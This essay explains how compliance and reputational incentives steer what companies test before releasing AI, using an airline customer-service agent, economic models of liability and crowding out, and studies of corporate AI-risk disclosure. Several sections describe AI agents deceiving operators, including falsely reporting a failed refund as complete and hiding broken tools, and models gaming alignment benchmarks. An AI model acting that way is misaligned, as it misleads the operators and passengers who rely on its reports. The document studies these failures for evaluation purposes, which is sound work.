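# How compliance and brand risk shape what companies test before releasing AI

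## What companies can test for, and whose risk they are managing

Companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI) usually test a system before they release it, and a structured test at this stage is called a pre-deployment evaluation. Some evaluations look for everyday faults, such as rude replies or wrong prices, while others look for rarer, more serious ones, such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. No company tests for everything, and companies choose what to test partly by how much a failure would harm the company itself. Under a compliance framing, a company treats safety as meeting legal, contractual or certification requirements, while under a brand-risk framing, it treats safety as avoiding outputs or events that would hurt its reputation. Many companies use both framings at once.

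### Six ways one product can fail

Suppose a software company sells airlines a customer-service agent, a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to write replies and carry out tasks through software tools. The company pays a model developer for access to the model rather than training its own. It writes the agent's instructions and connects it to tools that look up bookings, issue refunds and send email. An airline then makes the agent available to its passengers. Six of the system's failure modes, the specific ways it can go wrong, show how differently failures come to light.

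The most obvious failure is an offensive reply. A passenger asks about a lost suitcase and gets an insult. The passenger bears the harm, notices at once, and may post a screenshot. Testers can look for this failure by sending the agent thousands of provoking messages and scoring the replies. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a red team can adapt its attacks to the system, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. It adds that the team's makeup and instructions strongly affect what it finds, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

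Leaked personal data is harder to see. The agent might paste one passenger's passport number into an email to another. The first passenger bears the harm and may never hear of it, though the recipient might complain or an engineer might find the email in the logs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, which the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes ran together. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, including customer support and refunds, and nobody in the scenarios tried to trick the agent. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and data handling. A second model judged these against the full record of the agent's actions, including the text it passed to the email tool. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios, and agents often mishandled data in tasks they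 completed. The institutes also tracked criteria that never came into play, since an agent that fails before the email step leaks nothing and could otherwise be counted as safe.

Unequal treatment may be invisible in any single conversation. If the agent grants refunds less readily to passengers who write in imperfect English, each passenger sees one refusal with a plausible reason. Only someone who compares many cases will notice. A tester can write the same complaint in several versions, changing only the name or the style of English, run each version many times and compare the refund rates. This is a social-impact evaluation, which tests for or measures effects such as bias, unequal performance, privacy loss or environmental cost. The data-leakage test is another.

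The agent might also falsely promise a passenger that a ticket is refundable. The airline finds out when the passenger complains that the money never arrived. A filter for offensive language would let the message through because the wording is polite. *PROBE* (2026), a method for auditing such agents, separates three criteria: whether the agent did what the user asked, whether its text was harmless, and whether every step followed the operator's rules. An agent can pass the first two and fail the third, for instance by completing a booking but mentioning an internal fare code.

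Two recent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) address that third criterion. *CXBench* (2026) has 120 customer-service tasks from regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Fixed rules check the order of events and the agent's use of tools, and a language model judges whether statements were misleading. The paper notes that passing does not establish that a real deployment is lawful. *Beyond IVR* (2026), named after the automated phone menus these agents replace, represents standard operating procedures as graphs and generates test conversations from them, some with missing information or a failing tool.

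If someone uses the airline's chat window to get working attack code and turns it on a hospital, the harm falls on an organisation that has no dealings with the airline. Unless investigators trace the code back, neither the airline nor the software company learns that its product was involved. The relevant test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model could give serious help towards mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, testers typically give the model hacking tasks in a sealed environment and record how far it gets.

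Last, the agent may hide its own mistakes from its operator. The refund tool fails, and the agent reports that the refund has gone through. The passenger loses money and the airline loses track of its own accounts, but the operator reads only the final report, which looks fine. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give this failure an exact definition. Let *g* be the user's goal, τ the full log of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. A function Φ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

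Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*),

and since both sides can only be 0 or 1, this means that the report reads as a success while the log shows a failure.

Guo and colleagues tested for it by breaking things on purpose. In one of their five types of task, they disabled every tool for reading a file, asked a question about the file, and checked whether the agent admitted that it could not open it. Of the 11 models they tested, the worst failed to mention the problem in 97.5% of cases and the best in 27.5%. Those models are now old, so we can learn little from the rates about current ones, but the method is still usable. The definition also doesn't depend on why the report is wrong, so it would cover careless guessing as well as anything more strategic. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer benchmark that also covers fabricated tool results and concealed failures, uses a narrower definition that requires the behaviour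 to be goal-directed.

Misalignment evaluations test whether a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, for example by deceiving them or gaming its objective. Such a test is easy when the tester knows the truth, for example that a refund tool is broken. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

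### Company risk and external harm

Company risk is the loss a failure brings to the company itself, through fines, lawsuits, lost sales or a damaged reputation. External harm is the loss it brings to everyone else, whether or not the company pays for it. Most failures bring some of each, in very different proportions. The insult gives the passenger an unpleasant minute but could bring the airline a week of bad headlines. The attack code could shut down a hospital without any loss to the software company.

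Bengio and colleagues describe AI harms that fall on third parties as a market failure. They add that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, also separate risks to people and society from risks to the enterprise. They are more hopeful, because they think companies have become increasingly practised at assessing risks to people and society. Four of the five worked at Google, and they offer this view from professional experience, without data.

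The boundary between a company's own risk and the risk to its customers can also move. Once a legislature sets a fine for leaking data, a leak that harms an airline's passengers makes the airline lose money too. Press attention can have the same effect without any law. Where nothing links the two risks, they can lead to quite different test budgets.

### Who can run which test

The model developer, the software company and the airline form a supply chain, and each has access to a different part of the system. Allison-Hope and colleagues observe that a developer can better see how a system was trained and how it works, while the company deploying it can better see its actual inputs and outputs. For the six failures, this suggests roughly the following division.

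| Failure mode | Model developer | Company building the product | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive reply | Red-teams the model alone | Red-teams the finished agent | Tries difficult messages in a pilot |
| Leaked personal data | Tests with invented records | Checks every tool call in a mock system | Checks access rights and its own logs |
| Unequal treatment | Compares answers across groups on general questions | Runs paired complaints through the agent | Compares outcomes among real customers |
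| False promise | Can do little without knowing the buyer's rules | Tests against sample policies | Tests against its actual policies |
| Help with a cyberattack | Measures the model's full ability, with safeguards off | Tests its own filters and limits on tools | Can do very little |
| Hidden mistakes | Tests many kinds of task and studies training | Breaks tools and compares report with log | Compares reports with its own records |

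A developer's good test results may not hold after another company modifies the model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A company that buys a model and tunes it to sound kinder to stranded passengers would want to test it again.

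Timing also matters for the companies that develop the models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model shortly before its public release miss dangers that arise while the developer is already using the model internally, as well as weaknesses in the developer's own procedures, such as gaps in monitoring. Apollo, a safety lab, is preparing to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

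*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found this chain behind most of them, with almost all running on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two of its cases show how much a company's place in the chain matters. OpenAI makes both the model and the product in ChatGPT Agent, and it reported tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), false statements, fairness, weapons-related risks, cyber capabilities and autonomy, among others. HubSpot, a business-software company, offers Breeze, which lets customers assemble agents on top of OpenAI's models. HubSpot's safety documents centre on compliance certificates and data security. Its customers may use their agents in ways HubSpot cannot foresee, but they cannot inspect the underlying model.

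A company in HubSpot's position may reasonably leave tests related to biological weapons to the model developer, so its silence about them doesn't prove that compliance work pushed them aside. But risks can go untested if each company assumes that another has done the work, and information to check that assumption is getting scarcer. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

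### The documents that steer testing

These companies use several kinds of document to decide what to look for. A responsible-AI framework sets out a company's general rules for building and using AI, usually under principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. It covers problems like the offensive reply and the unequal refunds. A frontier safety framework is narrower. It sets out which severe risks a developer tests its most capable models for, and what the developer will do when a model reaches a given threshold.

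METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As of December 2025, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind listed misalignment by name, and Naver and xAI listed loss of control. Only Cohere and NVIDIA included unlawful discrimination. Some of these policies may have changed since.

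Before signing a contract, a buyer may send the supplier a list of questions called a vendor questionnaire. In a certificate or audit report, a third party attests that the supplier meets a standard. Common examples are SOC 2, which covers how a service company protects data, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Neither is a test of how a particular agent will treat a particular passenger. Staufer and colleagues found published compliance standards for 25 of their 30 agents, but references to an AI safety framework for only 15.

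Unlike the rest, laws carry penalties for companies that ignore them. New York City requires a specific audit for hiring software, and newer frontier AI laws require developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks.

### From stated concern to action

Managing safety as company risk may change which failure modes a company tests for before release, and that change may affect its other testing. More testing for insults and data leaks could crowd out dangerous-capability and misalignment evaluation, causing companies to do less of it. It could also complement that evaluation, causing companies to do more of it, if the money spent on staff and tools serves both. Crowding out could also happen in reverse, if a developer focused on catastrophic risks neglected bias and false promises. Establishing any of these effects requires evidence about the tests themselves, but most of the available evidence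 is about what a company says it worries about, what it publishes, or what it does with a result.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access. But the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Companies may also test their products without publishing the results. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but released neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of their 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They worked from public material and correspondence with developers, so these figures measure disclosure, and the companies may have run tests they did not publish. A developer that publishes a system card,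 the document that reports a model's tests and known limits, still chooses much of what goes in it. Publication can also be delayed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish.

Action is the hardest of the four to observe. Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. The 86% would include faults that a developer quietly fixed without crediting the outsiders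 who found them, as well as faults it did nothing about.

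## Why a company's own losses can point its tests elsewhere

Older work on accident law, employees' pay and auditing offers three arguments for how the gap between a company's own risk and the harm to others could shape its testing. Applying them to AI takes some inference.

### A company can lose only what it owns

Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion is choosing whether to test for a scandal over offensive replies or for catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses the model to carry out an attack that costs other people $1 trillion. The company could never pay for that damage, so the most it could lose is its own $10 billion.

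| | Offensive-reply scandal | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 20% | 0.1% |
| Loss to the company | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Loss to others | $10 million | $1 trillion |
| Company's expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm to others | $2 million | $1 billion |

An expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. The company expects to lose the same amount from each failure, although the misuse is 500 times worse for everyone else. If the attack cost others $2 trillion, the company's expected loss would not change. If investigators could trace only one such attack in ten back to the company, its expected loss from the attack would fall to $1 million, and it would have much more reason to test for insults than for misuse.

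Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general case. A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court orders. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *l* the harm it does and *y* the assets of whoever causes it. The best level of care for society minimises

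*x* + *p*(*x*)·*l*.

But a company that must pay for any accident it causes, and cares only about its average result, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*y*.

If *y*, the amount a company has to lose, is smaller than *l*, the harm it could cause, the company takes too little care, and if *y* is small enough it takes none. It may also do things it should not do at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because it has only $100 million to lose, though an accident could cost billions. Likewise, an AI company could test a model too little and release it when it should hold it back.

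The argument depends on the company paying only after the harm is done, and on nobody making it test beforehand. Shavell also supplied what is probably the best objection, which is that a negligence rule can make testing worthwhile for a company when strict liability does not. The reasoning above uses strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose $8 million of testing would halve the chance of catastrophic misuse. Under strict liability, the testing would save the company an expected $5 million, which is less than it costs, even though it would save others an expected $500 million. If a negligence rule required this testing, the company could escape liability completely by doing it, so it would spend $8 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

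If the tests cost $12 million, though, the company would refuse to run them under either rule. To apply negligence, a court would also need to know which tests a careful developer runs, which is hard because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring threats to human control. The comparison also depends on its assumptions. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when care costs money.

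The cap matters most for smaller developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. These judgments rest on figures from mid-2025, and Anthropic is now worth far more than the $60 billion or so that Trout gave. A company worth over $1 trillion could in principle cover the damage from even the attack in the example. Trout also cites evidence from outside AI, in studies of environmental damage that found companies took less care when they could not have paid for the harm.

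### Whether insurance and reputation fill the gap

Insurance could make a company consider losses beyond its own assets. An insurer charges for a possible catastrophe every year, before it happens, and can lower the premium or require a safety standard as a condition of cover. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures for $100,000 spends 70% of the premium on losses that would have fallen on someone else. For the AI company, the share would be 99%. A fair premium to insure the full $1 trillion would be $1 billion, while the company's own expected loss without insurance is $10 million.

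Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that when a government makes liability insurance compulsory, care tends to improve if insurers can observe it and to weaken if they cannot. An insurer could check whether an AI company ran a certain test, but could less easily judge how hard the testers tried to make the model fail.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that AI developers follow the nuclear power industry, where operators are liable regardless of fault, up to a limit, and must insure against that liability. For catastrophes too large for any insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that developers pay the government a fee based on the risk they pose. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, acknowledges that most existing policies almost certainly exclude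 war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways an AI catastrophe could happen.

Reputation can also make a company care about failures that no court would punish, and some developers have named it in interviews as a motive for testing. This motive is strongest when the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Trout finds that markets give companies less reason to prevent harm to third parties.

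*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this for a supply chain like the airline's, in which several competing firms build on one provider's AI model. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the firms money through damaged reputations or penalties, so they pay to make the AI model safer. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the access fees it negotiates do not give it the full value of its safety work. The firms' investment is a real point in favour of company risk, but Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

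A catastrophe could still hurt every AI company's reputation at once. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry. Even a near miss might frighten customers and investors, so a company could have a selfish reason to look for rare failures before they do much harm. However, each company benefits from its competitors' caution even if it takes no precautions itself, and its losses from a damaged reputation can't exceed what the company is worth.

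### Rewarded tests compete with other tests

The cap on losses explains why a company might value some tests too little, but not why doing more of one test would lead to less of another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies that problem for employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its example is teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores, who may work harder on the basic skills in the exam and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking or writing. The paper's general point is that incentive pay also directs employees' attention towards whatever their employer can measure.

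A company that tests AI is in a similar position, with regulators, customers and journalists in the employer's place. They can reward a test only if they know about it. A simple model in the spirit of Holmstrom and Milgrom's shows when this leads to crowding out. Let *t*₁ be the amount of testing that someone requires, such as a bias audit, and *t*₂ the amount of other testing, such as a search for hidden mistakes. Each unit brings the company a payoff of *b*₁ or *b*₂. The cost of all the testing is

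(*t*₁² + *t*₂²)/2 + γ·*t*₁·*t*₂,

where γ, a number between −1 and 1, says how the two kinds of testing affect each other's cost. If γ is positive, doing more of one makes the other more expensive. If it is negative, doing more of one makes the other cheaper.

The company maximises *b*₁*t*₁ + *b*₂*t*₂ minus this cost. It therefore keeps adding each kind of testing until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

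*b*₁ = *t*₁ + γ·*t*₂

*b*₂ = *t*₂ + γ·*t*₁

The first line gives *t*₁ = *b*₁ − γ·*t*₂. Putting this into the second gives *b*₂ = *t*₂ + γ·*b*₁ − γ²·*t*₂, and so

*t*₂ = (*b*₂ − γ·*b*₁)/(1 − γ²).

Now keep *b*₂ at 1 and double the payoff to required testing, perhaps because a legislature has introduced a fine.

| γ | Payoff to required testing (*b*₁) | Required testing (*t*₁) | Other testing (*t*₂) | Total |
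|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 2.14 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 5.00 |

With γ at 0.4, other testing falls by two-thirds, and it would stop if *b*₁ reached 2.5. With γ at −0.4, the same fine raises other testing from 1.67 to 2.14. Total testing goes up in both cases, so a company could truthfully say it tests more than ever while neglecting what nobody asked about. The model is symmetrical, so if a new law rewarded only dangerous-capability evaluation and γ were positive, social-impact evaluation would fall.

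Shared staff raise γ. If the same four engineers run the bias audit and the search for hidden mistakes, time spent on one is unavailable for the other. A fixed launch date also raises γ, because the company cannot delay the launch to fit in new tests. Shared tools lower γ. Suppose the software company from the airline example builds a system that logs every tool call, so that it can show a regulator where passport numbers went. Its testers can use the same logs to look for hidden mistakes. Early access to a model also lowers γ, since a team that gets a copy for one test can use it for others. Authority to delay a release has the same effect. If a company lets its testers stop a launch over a data leak, they may also be able to stop one over a more serious problem.

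A company can change γ, though, by hiring more people or giving different tests to separate teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another, so that rewards for the first do not draw attention from the second. A separate team with its own budget might bring γ close to zero. At zero, *t*₂ equals *b*₂ and the fine has no effect on it. Even then, the two teams may share a launch date. The model also holds *b*₂ constant, but the scandal that leads to a new rule may make a company more worried about other failures too.

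Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two tasks compete, an employer should reward the measurable one less strongly, and sometimes not at all, but should reward it more when the tasks support each other. The same rule about bias testing could therefore be harmful at one company and helpful at another.

One company's testing may also affect another's. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its product. In this model, a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than having no requirement. Tsoy does not find this effect in a model that includes competition between specialists and bargaining over fees, and concludes that minimum safety levels increase investment. Neither result comes from data on real companies, so the disagreement mainly shows how much the results depend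 on the models' assumptions.

### Tests that protect people from blame

The discussion so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker that adds up its losses, but the people who choose the tests have careers of their own. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), a lecture to accountants, distinguishes primary risks from secondary ones. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation because of it. Power argued that professions, companies and governments were spending more and more effort on secondary risks.

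Power traced much of the concern with reputation to 1995, when Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage unit, at sea. Shell had calculated that this was the least environmentally harmful option, but campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, and the company lost money. Managers could learn from this that a decision they can defend technically may still badly hurt the year's results. Reputation also changes what counts as important, because a small fine or a minor incident can do great damage once the media report it.

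Power worries that managers then add controls and keep records to show they followed a process. Staff start to fear being caught outside it, and this takes time and attention away from the original danger. Power mentions university references, which became so cautious that employers stopped finding them useful and hired consultants to check applicants instead.

An AI product manager might reason the same way. If the airline's agent insults a passenger, colleagues will ask who approved the agent and whether anyone ran the standard test, but if it hides its mistakes in a way no checklist covers, they may have nobody to blame. The manager is therefore safest running well-known tests that leave a clear record, even if a less structured search would be more likely to find something new.

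Power's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he acknowledges that for a company whose main asset is its name, damage to reputation is a primary risk and managing it is rational. He replies that individuals still have their own reasons to avoid blame. *Risk Management the Revealing Hand* defends formal risk management as a way to restrain corporate risk-taking. A compulsory checklist can force an overconfident team to discuss a failure it would rather ignore.

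American employment law offers better evidence about defensive procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied symbolic compliance, in which an organisation responds to a law by creating visible policies and offices that may change little in practice. Civil rights laws forbade discrimination but were often vague about what employers had to do. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, then gave them no real authority.

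Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fairness. Krieger and colleagues then found that employers were much more likely to win when a judge relied on the existence of a policy or office without checking whether it worked. Some of the policies may have been effective, so this doesn't prove that those employers had discriminated. But it suggests that having a policy or office can protect an organisation in court whether or not it protects employees.

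*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016), identifies three conditions that encourage this: an ambiguous law, no clear measures of success, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. A rule that told AI companies to do "appropriate testing" could easily meet all three. A company could respond with a committee and a certificate, or with a real test that has no pass mark and whose results can't change the product.

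Rules don't always end this way. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that employers promoted more women and minorities to management when they had specific goals and someone held them to account. Diversity training and networking programmes had much less effect. If the same is true of AI, a rule that names a failure, sets a threshold and requires someone to check the result should lead to more useful testing than a general duty to be responsible.

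### What each argument predicts

If companies decide how much to test based on their own capped losses, they will stop adding tests as a possible disaster grows beyond what they could pay for. Among companies with similarly capable models, the smaller ones will do less dangerous-capability evaluation. Companies will do more of it when they can lose money for skipping a test, before any harm occurs. A small developer that spent heavily on testing for rare catastrophes without pressure from a law, customer or insurer would be evidence against this argument, though its staff might just care about the danger.

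If the effect of a new testing requirement depends on whether it competes with other testing, it should reduce other testing when both rely on the same staff and launch date, and increase it when the company builds new tools or gains the authority to delay a launch. Checking this requires figures for both kinds of testing before and after the requirement, preferably along with figures from a similar company that the requirement didn't affect.

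If people test mainly to avoid blame, we would expect them to prefer familiar tests with clear records, especially when rules are vague. We would also expect reports and approvals to increase faster than changes to products. This explanation would be weaker if companies regularly looked for unfamiliar failures, delayed releases because of them and published unflattering results.

Any of these explanations could account for a company that tests thoroughly for insults but never for help with weapons, or the company may leave the weapons tests to its model developer. Outsiders can therefore learn the most when something changes, such as a new law or a public failure, and they can see which tests the company adds or drops.

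## The AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge

The risks a company names in public are the easiest sign of its priorities for outsiders to observe. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of AI risks. Companies often named discrimination and rarely named misalignment or dangerous capabilities. This fits the idea that companies attend mainly to risks to themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about what they test.

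### How the researchers counted

The team, mostly from the research group MIT FutureTech, selected the 100 companies with the highest market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. The rest were mostly sustainability reports, AI principles and policies that discussed AI risks.

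They then searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "reward hacking", and found 7,085 passages. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 risks from a catalogue called the MIT AI Risk Repository. A person reviewed the evidence and made the final decision for each company and risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised, even in one sentence, that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

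To check the model, people independently coded 500 passages. The model's agreement with these coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders' agreement with each other ranged from only 0.43 to 0.72. The model therefore did about as well as a second person would have, but people often disagreed about what counted.

To measure which risks matter most, the team used its own earlier survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at different levels of severity by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The catastrophic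 level meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so differences between the ratings of two risks may partly reflect who rated them.

### What companies named

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The table lists ten of the 24 risks.

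| Risk | Experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Acknowledged by the 13 general-purpose developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 85% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 62% |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | 46% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 69% |
| False information | 52% | 16% | 46% |
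| Toxic content | 29% | 9% | 54% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 31% |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2% | 15% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the 100 companies are low partly because they include companies such as Coca-Cola and Hermès, which would not be expected to look for misalignment. The last column is more useful because it covers the 13 companies that develop general-purpose models. This group includes all four companies that acknowledged dangerous capabilities and both that acknowledged misalignment. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination. However, the group is small and mixed. It includes Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but also China Mobile and AMD, which mainly makes chips.

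Only nine of the 100 companies mentioned toxic content, which is surprisingly few. This category covers the airline agent's insult, the most obvious kind of brand embarrassment. If companies named risks according to how bad the headlines would be, we would expect toxic content to rank higher.

Saeri and colleagues also compared the order in which experts ranked the risks by severity with the order in which companies acknowledged them. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Rho was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28. This interval is too wide to show whether companies moderately neglect the most severe risks or slightly favour them.

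Part of the mismatch also comes from risks, such as power centralisation, that hardly any product test could detect. If we leave out the catalogue's six socioeconomic and environmental risks and recalculate from the published figures, rho rises to about 0.11, which is still close to zero. Developers also named discrimination far more often than misalignment, although the experts rated the two as almost equally severe on this measure, at 39%.

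A company's own exposure better predicted which risks it acknowledged. The experts rated, on a five-point scale, how badly each risk could hurt each sector. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point was associated with a 7.4-percentage-point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. The experts' view of which companies were responsible for addressing a risk made no apparent difference to whether companies acknowledged it. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and general-purpose AI developers among the most responsible for addressing them.

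This is roughly what we would expect if companies named risks to themselves more readily than harm to others. The effect is modest, though, because even when the experts rated a company's sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, the company did not acknowledge it 77% of the time. The information sector, which includes software and telecoms, may also explain part of the pattern, since the experts rated it extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk and its companies acknowledged the most risks.

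### Attacks on the company and attacks with its products

Weapons and cyberattacks came second, at 35%. The experts rated this category among the five most severe risks, and dangerous-capability evaluations test for this kind of harm. Its high ranking seems to contradict the idea that companies overlook severe risks, but the category covers any use of AI to build malware or weapons, whoever the victim is.

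In four examples from Saeri and colleagues, T-Mobile and PepsiCo are worried about attacks on themselves, while Google and Microsoft describe harm that someone could do with their products. T-Mobile expects attackers to use AI to get around security controls and hide the evidence, and PepsiCo expects generative AI to help attackers create new malware. Google describes a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on poorly protected organisations, and Microsoft describes one that gives attackers significant help against targets such as critical infrastructure.

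The paper does not say how many of the 35 companies meant each kind, but its breakdowns allow a guess. Eight of the 35 develop general-purpose models, and five belong to a group of 25 companies in mining, construction and manufacturing. An oil or soft drink company's products offer little help to a hacker. So most of the 27 companies that don't develop general-purpose models were probably thinking of attacks on their own networks. They might respond by testing their defences, for example by sending staff fake phishing emails, but this would not show what a model can do for an attacker.

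Because the categories overlap, the 4% figure for "dangerous capabilities" also undercounts the companies, including AI developers, that worry about what dangerous-capability evaluations cover. The team placed Microsoft's statement about AI helping attackers under weapons and cyberattacks, although a dangerous-capability evaluation would measure a model's ability to give that help.

### What companies tell investors

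American law requires listed companies to file an annual report called a 10-K, which must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) and found that the share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

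The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. Legal concerns, such as lawsuits and the cost of compliance, were the most common, averaging 11 sentences per filing. Competition averaged eight, risks to society five and reputation two. These averages look too high for 444 sentences, perhaps because they leave out companies that never raised a given concern, so the order is more reliable than the numbers. The large technology firms often blamed risks to society on misuse by third parties and seldom acknowledged their own part in them. Cognizant, an IT services firm, told investors that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins.

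In 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk, up from 12% in 2023, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), a release from the Conference Board, a business research group. Reputation ranks first among the risks in the group's work. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025), which reported on an earlier count, listed privacy, false statements and bias among the reputational risks that companies mentioned. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put privacy and discrimination under risks to society. A sentence about a biased hiring tool could therefore count as a concern for reputation in one study and for society in the other. The same failure can be both, and because filings are written for investors, companies have reason to stress their own losses.

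### Why a named risk is not a test

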